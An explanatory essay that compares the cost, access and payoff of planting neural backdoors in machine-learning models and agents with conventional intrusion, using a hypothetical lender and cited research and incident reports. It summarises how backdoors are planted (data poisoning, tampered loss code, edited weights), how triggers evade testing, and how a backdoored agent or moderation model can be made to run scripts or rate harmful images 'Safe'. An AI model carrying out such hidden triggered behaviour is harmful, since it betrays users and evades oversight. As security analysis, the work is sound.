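# Would an attacker choose a neural backdoor? Cost, access and payoff compared with conventional intrusion

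## What a neural backdoor is and what it competes with

A neural backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on nearly every input, but does something an attacker chose when it receives a particular kind of input, called the trigger. Researchers have been building them since 2017, at first in image classifiers and more recently in AI agents that run commands on a user's computer. Attackers can achieve most of the same ends with older tools, such as stolen passwords, software flaws, compromised software packages and bribable employees. A defender with a limited budget therefore needs to know whether anyone would bother to plant a backdoor.

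### Models, weights and training

A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In a February 2026 post on finding backdoors, Microsoft divides a language model into its weights and the code that uses them to produce answers.

Suppose a lender's customers upload pay slips and bank statements with their loan applications. The lender runs a document classifier, a model that labels files. It converts each file into numbers, combines them with its weights through successive layers of arithmetic, and produces scores for "genuine" and "forged". Files it labels genuine go straight through, and those it labels forged go to a human reviewer. Its weights came from training rather than from hand-written rules for spotting forgeries. A program ran the classifier on thousands of documents with known labels,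 measured how far off its scores were (called the loss), adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeated the process many times.

Training a large model from nothing takes more computing power than most businesses have, so the lender probably fine-tuned an existing one, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of the lender's own documents. It may have used an adapter, a small add-on file of weights (LoRA is the common kind) that changes what a large model does without altering the original file. It could well have started with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, from a model hub such as Hugging Face. These are ordinary practices, but they fill part of the lender's systems with weights that strangers chose, and those weights are numbers that a person cannot read the way a programmer reads code.

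### The first backdoored networks

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines what a dishonest supplier could do to a customer who outsources the training of a neural network or downloads a finished model, and who checks it on test examples before using it. The attacker wants the backdoored network to agree with an honestly trained one on ordinary inputs, so that the customer finds nothing wrong in testing. When an input contains the trigger, the network should produce whatever output the attacker has chosen.

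The team got both by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies false labels and trained the network as usual. The network kept the structure the customer had specified, and only its weights differed. For handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner. The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of marked digits, while its error on unmarked ones rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For American traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

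A customer's test cannot catch the backdoor, because the customer does not know the trigger and so never includes it in the test examples. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a network trained on American signs to recognise Swedish ones, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The effect was much weaker than in the original networks, which misread at least nine in ten stop signs with the trigger.

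### From planting to payoff

A backdoor in the lender's classifier might make it accept as genuine any file that carries a certain mark, such as an odd string of characters in the footer. To profit from it, a fraud ring has to get through four stages, and failure at any one wastes the effort spent on the others.

The ring starts by altering the training data, the training code or the weights. To alter the data, it slips forged documents that carry the mark, labelled "genuine", into whatever the lender trains on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that an attacker need only compromise the part of the training code that computes the loss. Their code created poisoned examples during training, so the attacker never had to see the data or the finished model. An attacker can also edit the weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and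 colleagues (2026) planted a working backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network.

An altered model is useful to the attacker only if the lender deploys it. The ring might publish it on a model hub under a name close to that of a popular model, sell the lender a training service, or get someone with access to swap the file. The backdoor then has to survive the lender's tests and fine-tuning, and it is lost when the lender switches to an unrelated model.

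The trigger then has to reach the model. This is easy for the ring, because anyone may upload a pay slip. Users can also submit images to content moderation systems, and *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that uses this access. Its model normally flags harmful images but rates the same images "Safe" when they carry a pattern too faint to notice. The attacker controls only the picture, not the written policy that the model applies. The attacker doesn't always have to deliver the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to rate every review containing a certain name as positive, whoever had written it.

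How much an attacker gains from a backdoor depends on what the model's output controls. A classifier's output controls one decision, so after a forged pay slip is labelled "genuine", the ring still needs the lender to approve the loan and pay it out, and needs to be gone before anyone asks about repayments. An agent's output can be a command, and Zeng and colleagues point out that a few words are enough to fetch and run a script of any length. If the agent has network access and its user's credentials, the attacker then has roughly what a remote login would give.

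### The other ways to the same loan

The ring could also attack the lender without a neural backdoor. It could trick a reviewer into typing a password on a fake login page, then approve its own applications. It could look for a flaw in the upload portal that lets an outsider change a record from "forged" to "genuine". If nobody who could fix the flaw knows about it, it is called a zero-day. The lender's software, like most software, depends on packages that other people maintain, so the ring could put malicious code in an update to one of them, and that code would run on the lender's machines. Or the ring could pay a reviewer who is in debt to help. These are all forms of conventional intrusion, which compromises code, credentials or infrastructure, sometimes with an insider's help, and doesn't change what the model has learned.

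A backdoor also competes with attacks that leave the model unmodified, though discussions of backdoors tend to overlook them. An attacker who can choose the model's input may be able to use an adversarial example, which is an input built to make an unmodified model err. For language models the nearest equivalent is prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text that the model reads. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels achieves what an adversarial patch achieves, but requires the attacker to change the model as well as the picture. A backdoor therefore has to offer something extra. It might work more reliably, work on inputs the attacker never touches, or have a trigger that looks innocent. A defender can try to filter out injected instructions, as Zeng and colleagues note, but a backdoor's trigger can be the ordinary name of a company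 or a server.

### Malware that travels with a model

In reports, "malicious model" can mean either a model file that carries ordinary malware or a model with a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft distinguishes the two. An attacker can hide a program in a model file or in the data that comes with it, so that loading the model runs the program. That is a conventional attack, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. A backdoor in the weights runs no foreign program. The model has learned to produce the attacker's output when a certain condition holds.

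A case from November 2026 shows how different the two are. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of the five contained a Windows remote-access trojan, a program that hands control of the machine to an outsider. The trojan was stored after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models does not read. To launch it, the attacker rewrote the chat template, a small script that formats each conversation before it reaches the model. The new template contained an instruction to open every answer with a command for the user to copy, and that command unpacked the trojan. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in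 GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), though one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models.

Other finds have even less to do with machine learning. ReversingLabs found two Hugging Face models with malicious code in their pickle files, a Python format that can run code when loaded. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose files were a program for stealing credentials. The same account later published a "model" with no weights, so it could not have contained a neural backdoor.

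In practice, an attack counts as conventional if someone can remove it from the model file without changing the weights. Düzgün's tool does this for the trojans and the chat templates. A neural backdoor exists only in the weights, so removing it means changing them. The other three models in the scan appear from the outside to have neural backdoors, because a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert a hidden order to download and run a script. These are also conventional attacks, since replacing the template stops the behaviour.

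A few attacks fall between neural backdoors and conventional intrusion. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes one called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in the file tampers with the model when the file is loaded, so the attacker never has to put an openly malicious model on a hub where others could inspect it.

None of the five models in the November scan was found to have a neural backdoor. The attackers were already publishing models, and they chose to put a trojan or a doctored script in them. Microsoft also said that month that it had not seen the neuron-editing technique of Zeng and colleagues in real use (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). Both are some evidence about what attackers prefer, but the scan is biased because it looked for hidden programs and bad templates and would have missed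 a competent backdoor in the weights.

### Substitutes and complements

For the fraud ring, bribing a reviewer and backdooring the classifier are substitutes. Either gets the forged pay slip through, so the ring compares them and takes the better one.

Often, though, attackers use the two together, because an intrusion is how the backdoor gets into the model. The attack on training code by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov begins with a conventional software compromise. Dabholkar and colleagues mention an intruder or insider who tampers with a model already in production, and Zeng and colleagues worry about an employee with write access to the weights. A backdoor can also enable an intrusion, when its trigger makes an agent run a command that lets an intruder in.

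If the ring must break into the lender's network to plant the backdoor, it has to do all the work of a break-in as well as make the backdoor. Once inside, someone who can overwrite the classifier's weights may well be able to edit the loan database too. The ring would then need a reason to leave a backdoor instead of taking the money, such as wanting to keep cheating after the lender has changed its passwords.

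Defenders who better protect passwords and portals make a neural backdoor relatively more attractive if the attacker can use it instead of a conventional intrusion. If the backdoor depends on such an intrusion, the same protection guards against both.

### The easiest way in

*Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, the opening chapter of Pfleeger's textbook *Security in Computing*, describes an old rule of computer security called the principle of easiest penetration. Defenders should assume that an intruder will use any way in that is open. A burglar, for example, does not attack a two-inch metal door when there is a window. The easiest way in may not be the obvious one or the most strongly defended one, and strengthening the defences on one route may lead intruders to use another.

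The principle does not quite justify dismissing neural backdoors, as people do, on the ground that attackers always have an easier way in. The same chapter describes a designer who, when told of a flaw in his wireless security system, answered "that would work, but no attacker would try it". The textbook warns readers not to believe this at all. But the chapter also says that an attack needs method, opportunity and motive. Research since 2017 has supplied the method, and model hubs supply some of the opportunity. Motive is more doubtful, since an attacker has little reason to use a neural backdoor when an easier method achieves the same result.

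Cormac Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds a limit to the textbook rule. There are billions of users and far fewer attackers, so most people never meet an intruder who tries everything. Attackers who want money stop when the average gain no longer covers the cost, which includes finding worthwhile victims and turning access into cash. They have no use for an easy way in that leads to nothing they can sell.

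"Easiest" therefore has to cover the price of the attempt, the odds that it works, the risk of getting caught and what the attacker gains, as well as technical difficulty. On most of these counts, exploiting a reused password or a reviewer in debt looks hard to beat. What would have to be true of the target and the attacker for a backdoor to be the easiest way in?

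## How to compare two attacks on the same target

A fair comparison keeps the attacker's goal fixed and changes only the method. The fraud ring wants, say, $1 million in loans that it will never repay, and a backdoor in the lender's document classifier is only one way to get them. An analyst who starts by asking whether someone could backdoor the classifier will nearly always answer yes, but that answer doesn't show whether an attacker would choose a backdoor over other methods.

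### Start from the goal

Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, begin by listing "primary threats", the events that directly harm the victim. These include losing market share to a competitor with stolen designs, but not a bug in the firewall. By the same standard, a lender's primary threats include a payout on forged documents but not a backdoored classifier. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue similarly that no real attacker wants to poison a dataset for its own sake, only as a means of getting something past a system.

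Once the attacker's goal is fixed, the comparison can include attacks that don't involve machine learning. Researchers often justify work on adversarial examples by the risk that someone could subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) compares this with knocking the sign over, which requires no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Knocking the sign over is also an alternative to the backdoor in the *BadNets* experiment, which was triggered by a Post-it on the sign. But the goal must include any conditions the attacker cares about. If the crash must look like an accident, knocking the sign over is a worse choice.

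Apruzzese and colleagues also studied attacks on models in use. A security company's phishing detector used image classifiers to spot copied login pages, and in July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as too uncertain to decide. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 possible adversarial examples. The tricks were mostly crude, such as blurred logos, cropped images and a company name in the wrong lettering. In a 2020 contest to get malware past detectors, the winners beat every detector by embedding each sample in another program.

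This is decent evidence that attackers try simple things first. But the phishing sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Neither case involved backdoors.

### Expected net value

Each route then gets a single number, its expected net value:

**expected net value = pB − C − qL**

Here p is the chance that the attack achieves the goal, and B is the payoff if it does. C is the cost of mounting the attack, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the attacker loses if caught. A rational attacker chooses the attack with the highest value, or does nothing if every value is negative.

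Buldas and colleagues use a slightly more detailed version, with separate penalties for attackers caught after a success and after a failure. In one of their examples, the prize is $150,000, the chance of success is 10% and the attack costs $14,000, so the expected profit before penalties is $1,000. Penalties average $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure, or $1,100 overall, which is qL in the shorter formula. The attack therefore has an expected loss of $100, and a rational attacker would not attempt it.

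B is the attacker's gain, which may differ greatly from the victim's loss. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a company that loses money in a ransomware attack but recovers without paying, so the attacker earns nothing.

C has to include people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 27% never mentioned economics, and that those which did try to measure cost often overlooked human effort. A phishing contest in 2021 shows how this omission can mislead. The winning pair needed 320 queries to get ten pages past seven detectors, while the contestant in third place needed 608. Researchers commonly measure an attack's cost by its number of queries, and by that measure the pair did better. But the pair finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant,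 working alone, finished on day 12, although the pair spent some of that time waiting to see how others scored. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model, meaning a description of who might attack and how, must include the cost of the attack to the attacker and of the countermeasure to the defender.

The chance p covers a whole campaign, because an attacker whose phishing email fails can send another. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models this with repeated tries. If each try works with chance s, at least one of y tries works with chance 1 − (1 − s)^y, so two tries at 0.3 give 0.51. This assumes the tries are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances once a defender has noticed one of them. If s is low enough, the attacker doesn't try at all, which happens at an s of just under 10% when a success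 is worth ten times the cost of a try. Retrying matters for the comparison because a second phishing email costs little, whereas a second backdoor may need a new model and a new way of getting it to the target.

### The chain behind a backdoor's odds

For a backdoor, p is a product of five chances:

**p = access × implant × survival × trigger reached × effect obtained**

These five probabilities cover the stages from planting to payoff. *Access* is the chance that the ring can alter the model the lender will use, and *implant* is the chance that the alteration works. *Survival* is the chance that the backdoor is still there when the ring needs it. *Trigger reached* is the chance that the mark reaches the model intact, since a system that shrinks or re-scans uploads might erase it. *Effect obtained* is the chance that the model gives the wrong label and the ring receives the payout.

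If the chance of each link holding is estimated on the assumption that the earlier links have held, the chances can be multiplied even if the links affect one another. Buldas and colleagues also multiply the chances of the steps that an attack needs, but they treat the steps as independent and admit that this may be wrong. It could easily be wrong here, because fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without removing it. An analyst who takes the chance for the last link from a laboratory test of a backdoor that has not been through fine-tuning will therefore set it too high.

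An attack with five steps that each succeed four times in five will work only about one time in three. The analyst therefore has to break down the intrusion in the same detail as the backdoor, or the backdoor will look worse simply because someone listed more of its steps.

Buldas and colleagues break down every route in their main example, in which a competitor stands to gain $6 million from getting a software company's source code. They based the example on a real company but changed the figures. Hiring a hacker is by far the cheapest route, at about $11,000 in all, but the hacker needs a bug to exploit, and the chance that there is one is only 0.6%. The other steps reduce the chance of success to 0.27%, and the attack is worth about $4,300. A physical robbery costs $101,000, succeeds 45% of the time and is worth almost $2.5 million. Bribing a programmer costs $1 million and loses $561,000.

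The comparison should also allow for plans that combine attacks. Buldas and colleagues choose the best option at each fork separately, which can miss the best overall plan. In *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Jürgenson and Willemson give exact rules and prove that the attacker never does worse under them than under Buldas and colleagues' method, though the amount of computation grows very quickly with the size of the problem.

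### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the ring is choosing between breaking into the lender's systems and planting a backdoor in the lender's classifier. The inputs below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Intrusion | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.126 |
| Payoff (B) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected payoff (pB) | $300,000 | $126,000 |
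| Cost (C) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss from getting caught (qL) | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| **Expected net value** | **$230,000** | **$11,000** |

The ring chooses the intrusion, even though the expected loss from getting caught is more than three times as high as with the backdoor. The backdoor is barely worth attempting, because the ring would lose $1,600 on average if the chance that the trigger reaches the model were 0.45 instead of 0.5.

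The intrusion's chance of success affects the comparison most. Changing it by 10%, from 0.3 to 0.27 or 0.33, moves the gap between the two routes by $30,000. A 10% change in the payoff moves the gap by $17,400, in any one link of the backdoor's chain by $12,600, and in the backdoor's cost by $10,000. The two routes tie if the intrusion's chance of success drops to about 0.08.

No single improvement to the backdoor has that effect. The backdoor would be worth $111,000 if it cost nothing to build, and $137,000 if either access were certain or the trigger were certain to reach the model. The ring would need both certain access and a certain trigger, which would raise the value to $389,000. An analyst with a week for this comparison should therefore probably spend most of it assessing how well the lender's ordinary defences work.

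In the source-code example too, the odds matter more than the penalties. When Buldas and colleagues halved the robber's chance of breaking in, the competitor's plan became a heavy loss, but when they doubled the average penalties, it stayed profitable.

### The break-even payoff

People sometimes suppose that a big enough prize would justify a backdoor. Whether it would depends on which route is more likely to succeed. Write K for an attack's total expected cost, C + qL, and use 1 for the intrusion and 2 for the backdoor. The two routes are worth the same when

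p₁B − K₁ = p₂B − K₂

and solving for B gives the break-even payoff:

**B\* = (K₂ − K₁) / (p₂ − p₁)**

Suppose a better backdoor succeeded 40% of the time at the same total cost of $115,000, while the intrusion succeeded 30% of the time and cost $70,000. The break-even payoff would be the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success, $45,000 / 0.1, or $450,000. The ring would prefer the intrusion for smaller payoffs and the backdoor for larger ones.

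With the backdoor's original 0.126 chance of success, the formula gives a break-even prize of about −$259,000. A real prize can't be negative, so the intrusion has the higher expected payoff whatever the prize. A bigger prize widens the gap, because each extra $1 million adds $300,000 to the intrusion's expected payoff and only $126,000 to the backdoor's.

A backdoor that is less likely to succeed can still be the better choice if it is also cheaper, but only for small prizes. If its total expected cost were $20,000, the break-even payoff would be about $287,000, and the backdoor would lose money on prizes below about $159,000. The ring would therefore choose it only for prizes between those two figures. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) reached a related result for adversarial examples. It measured how well various attacks worked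 against various models and what the computing cost each side, then used game theory to find what a rational attacker and defender would do. It found that some cheap attacks that earlier researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice were feasible choices.

This comparison assumes that both routes pay the same, but the backdoor might pay more if, for example, it could also be used against other lenders. To match the intrusion's $230,000 in the example, it would have to pay ($230,000 + $115,000) / 0.126, or about $2.74 million. Anyone who thinks the ring would choose the backdoor at those odds and costs has to explain where the extra $1.74 million would come from.

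### The access test

The access test rules out some backdoors before anyone estimates a probability. A backdoor fails the test if an attacker with the access needed to plant it could use that access to reach the goal more simply.

Engineers who handle reports of software flaws use much the same reasoning. Raymond (2026), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, describes a report to Microsoft that an attacker could disable two security features by changing certain Windows settings. This was true, but only an administrator can change those settings. Raymond likens the report to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside. An earlier post in the same series, with the same title (Microsoft, 2024), describes an attack that rewrites another program's memory, which is fairly similar to overwriting a model's weights. That attack also requires the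 attacker to have access to the system already.

An intruder with full control of the lender's loan server fails the test, at least if the goal is one large payout. Once the intruder has access, the probabilities of the remaining links in the example multiply to 0.252. Changing records directly is the better route if it has a higher chance than that of getting the money, even before counting the cost of making a backdoor. An employee who is about to leave the lender might still prefer the backdoor, because it can keep working after their access ends.

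A stranger who publishes a model on a hub has no access to the lender, so has fewer alternatives. The most obvious is to put ordinary malware in the same file, as the attackers in the November 2026 scan did. The malware may fail if the lender scans its downloads, and in that case a backdoor in the weights passes the test. A backdoor planted by someone who can only submit documents that end up in the training data might also pass, since that access gives no control over the lender's computers. But anyone who can submit a document can also try a better forgery or an adversarial example, and the backdoor has to beat those too.

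### When there are many victims

A criminal group rarely builds a tool for one use, so B often has to cover many victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so small programs have mostly been poor targets. Attackers have had to choose between generic attacks on many people, such as encrypting their files for ransom, and putting a lot of work into one rich victim. By this formula, a backdoor is most attractive in a popular model, where a single development cost covers many deployments.

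Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models weaken the trade-off by making it cheap to tailor an attack to each victim. In emails from 150 Enron employees, a language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. This lets conventional intruders earn more from each machine they break into. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is mostly speeding up familiar attacks, with limited evidence of entirely new kinds. If that continues, conventional intrusion will offer a better return, even if backdoors also get cheaper.

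*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) separates the attacker's one-off costs from the cost of each use. Each attacked input earns a reward if it works and may bring a penalty if it fails, and the total has to cover the initial outlay. The paper concludes that the most influential factor in practice may be how many inputs the attacker can control. It is about adversarial examples, but a backdoor has the same cost structure. If each forged application brings in $10,000, the ring needs to get 100 of them paid to make its $1 million. If it can submit only five without attracting attention, it earns at most $50,000, which doesn't cover the cost of a $100,000 backdoor.

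Samsinger and colleagues also account for the drawbacks of defending. One well-known method of hardening an image classifier lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. If all errors count equally, the undefended classifier does better as long as fewer than about 17% of the images are attacks.

A large number of possible victims is worth less to an attacker who can't tell which ones will be profitable. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* separates attacks whose cost hardly grows with the number of victims, such as phishing, from those that require work on each victim. Phishing reaches millions of people, but defenders notice it quickly. An attacker who has to work on each victim needs a cheap way to find the good ones. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 has to be profitable, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as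 common among worthwhile victims as among the rest.

A backdoored model on a hub could have both problems. Publishing it costs the same however many people download it, but the publisher may not know who they are, and exploiting each one might require learning how a different company handles loans. An attacker who gains access must still turn it into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so password thieves need "money mules" to receive the money and pass it on in a form that can't be reversed. According to Herley, the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. The number of victims in the formula should therefore include only those the attacker can find and profit from, and there may be far fewer of them than downloads.

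### Attackers who do not want money

One objection is that governments do not maximise profit and may instead want intelligence, sabotage or influence. Carlini and colleagues and Herley limit their analysis to attackers who want money.

B can stand for any outcome the attacker values, measured by how much the attacker would pay for it. Buldas and colleagues do this for motives such as spreading fear or winning the respect of other hackers, though they admit that terrorism fits their model badly. The figures will be rough. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, calls the benefits of cyber operations "highly situational and subjective" and argues that comparisons make sense only for specific operations with specific goals. The reasoning can also become circular, since an analyst can make any attack look rational by inventing a large enough B. An analyst can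 avoid this by settling on B before looking at the routes and justifying any difference in B between them.

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. It set the programme back by less than three months and probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. According to a summary of the longer study on ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars. But both sides seem to have valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither is likely to have worried much about cost.

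When B is very large, the comparison depends almost entirely on the chance of success. If the prize were worth $10 billion, the difference between the example's success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.126 would be worth $1.74 billion, and the $80,000 difference in cost would be irrelevant. A rich government could afford a backdoor, though Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even governments have limited resources. But it has more reason than a fraud ring to choose the attack more likely to work. PwC's *Annual Threat Dynamics 2026* (2026) reports that attackers "across motivations" increasingly log in with compromised accounts instead of breaking in, because this gets them the most for the least effort.

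The risk of exposure could change the answer. A government that gets caught might face a diplomatic crisis or a retaliatory attack, and lose as much as it would gain from success. L then equals B, and the expected net value becomes (p − q)B − C. With the example's odds of success, and ignoring the small difference in cost, a government would choose the backdoor if it lowered the chance of getting caught by more than 17.4 percentage points.

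## What conventional intrusion costs

The $20,000 that the fraud ring spent on breaking into the lender was made up, but much of what the ring would need has a market price. Criminals sell stolen passwords and ready-made access to company networks, and brokers publish what they will pay for zero-days. Most of these figures are asking prices or offers rather than completed sales, so they are better for ranking methods of intrusion by cost than for estimating what any one method costs.

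### Passwords and phishing

The cheapest way to break in is with an employee's password. Criminals collect passwords with infostealers, programs that copy saved logins and session cookies from an infected computer. Session cookies are small files that keep a user logged in. The data stolen from one computer, called a log, sells for $5 to $50, according to SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026). If the lender also asks staff for a code from their phones, the ring can pay $120 to $350 a month to rent a phishing kit that gets around this by stealing the session cookie.

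Ten logs and three months' rent would cost at most $1,550. The ring's time is likely to cost more, because someone has to find a log with a working login for this lender, or talk an employee into using the fake page, and then learn how the loan system works. Low prices help less here than they would if the ring could accept any victim, because there may be no log for this lender on sale.

The ring also has to launder the money. SOCRadar puts the usual fee at about 2%, or $20,000 on $1 million, but a backdoor's proceeds would need laundering too, so this hardly affects the comparison.

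### Ready-made access

Access brokers break into companies' networks and sell the access to others. The security company Rapid7 found that the average starting price on three criminal forums in the second half of 2024 was just over $2,700, and that 39% of sales were in the $500 to $1,000 range, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. A year later, Rapid7 looked at five forums and found an average of $113,275, but one newly added forum with extremely high prices pulled the average up (*Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing*, Rapid7, 2026). On RAMP, an invitation-only forum used by ransomware groups, the average was almost $6,400, for companies with an average claimed revenue of about $440 million.

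Buyers seem to pay far less than $113,275. Rapid7 counted 530 sale threads in six months, which would total about $60 million at that average price. According to The Record, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, saw only about $14 million go to access brokers, though it can count only the accounts it has linked to them. The Record also cites an estimate by Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

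Some access sells cheaply because a buyer can't do much with it. Access that gives control of a large company's whole network can cost five or six figures, according to SOCRadar. A reasonable guess for a mid-sized lender is a few thousand dollars, which leaves most of the example's $20,000 for getting from the network to the money.

Forum prices also exclude access that groups trade by prior arrangement. Mandiant, a Google-owned company, investigates break-ins. In 30% of the ransomware attacks it investigated in 2025, the attackers used access that another group had already gained, twice the share in 2024 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median time between the first break-in and the hand-over was 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. That is too short to negotiate a sale on a forum, and the first group often installs the second group's malware during the break-in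 itself, so the two must have agreed terms beforehand.

### What buyers pay for zero-days

Zero-days cost far more. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* collects buyers' published prices as of early 2026, including those of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that resells to institutions.

| What the flaw gives an attacker | Crowdfense's published price |
|---|---|
| Control of an iPhone without any action by its owner | $5–7 million |
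| The same for a Windows computer | $1 million |
| Ability to run code on a Microsoft SharePoint or SAP business server | $250,000 |
| Ability to run code on a common make of company firewall | about $100,000 |
| The same for a home router | about $50,000 |

Trend Micro argues that exploits for firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network are underpriced for the access they give, which is why state-backed spies favor them.

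Exploit brokers tend to pay less than they advertise. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) estimates that they have usually paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised up to $20 million (SecurityWeek). Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, sold it eight zero-day exploits (The Hacker News, 2026), for which the same paper puts the confirmed payments at $1.3 million, or about $162,000 each. Williams had stolen the exploits from his employer, so the price may be a poor guide to what they cost to develop. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison and had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other property (Infosecurity Magazine, *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*), which gives a real value for L, the attacker's loss if caught.

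A flaw is also only part of an intrusion. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes the defect, the basic technique for exploiting it, the chain of exploits needed to take over a system, and the resulting access, and argues that people often confuse their prices. The most useful price to compare with a backdoor's is therefore that of a completed intrusion. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists examples from leaked documents of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, including $10,000 to $75,000 for getting into one email inbox and $55,000 for a contract to break into Vietnam's economy ministry.

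A fraud ring would rarely buy a top-priced zero-day for a single lender. If it spent $250,000 instead of $20,000 and its chance of success stayed at 0.3, the attack's expected net value would fall to zero. To profit, it would need a much higher chance of success or several victims.

### How intruders actually get in

Incident reports add to the price data by showing what attackers use, not just what they could buy. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's own investigations in 2025. Both find that exploiting software flaws is now the most common way attackers get in.

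| First way in | Verizon, all breaches | Verizon, finance and insurance | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 22% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 20% | 17% (11% by voice, 6% by email) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 15% | 9% |

Insiders account for another 6% of Mandiant's cases. Most were North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired, but Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees for their passwords. An attacker could realistically get into the lender by bribing a reviewer who is in debt.

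The figures for exploited flaws combine zero-days with flaws that the victim could already have fixed. Attackers sometimes exploit the same flaw both before and after a fix is available. At least four groups probably used a flaw in SAP's business software before SAP issued a fix in April 2025, and Mandiant saw six more start using it afterwards. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often were all first exploited as zero-days. Across all the flaws it tracked, the first exploitation came an average of seven days before the fix.

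Attackers still succeed with publicly known flaws because companies are slow to install fixes. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. A ring that can't afford a zero-day can wait for someone else's to become public and then look for lenders that haven't patched.

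Neither report names a tampered model as a route. This is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because investigators look for compromised machines and accounts, and a backdoor that mislabels a few pay slips would leave them little to find.

### Two long operations

For a criminal ring targeting one lender, the right comparison is using a stolen password or exploiting a vulnerable firewall. A backdoor in a widely used model takes more patience and could reach many more victims, so a fairer comparison is a long supply-chain compromise, such as the well-documented XZ Utils and SolarWinds cases.

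XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. In 2021 it had one unpaid maintainer. Late that year someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes. In 2022 other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should let someone else help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

The releases of 24 February and 9 March 2024 contained a backdoor into SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. Jia Tan had hidden the code in compressed test files, and a script added it during the build. Like a neural backdoor, it had a trigger. It ran only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so nobody else could use it or find it by scanning the internet.

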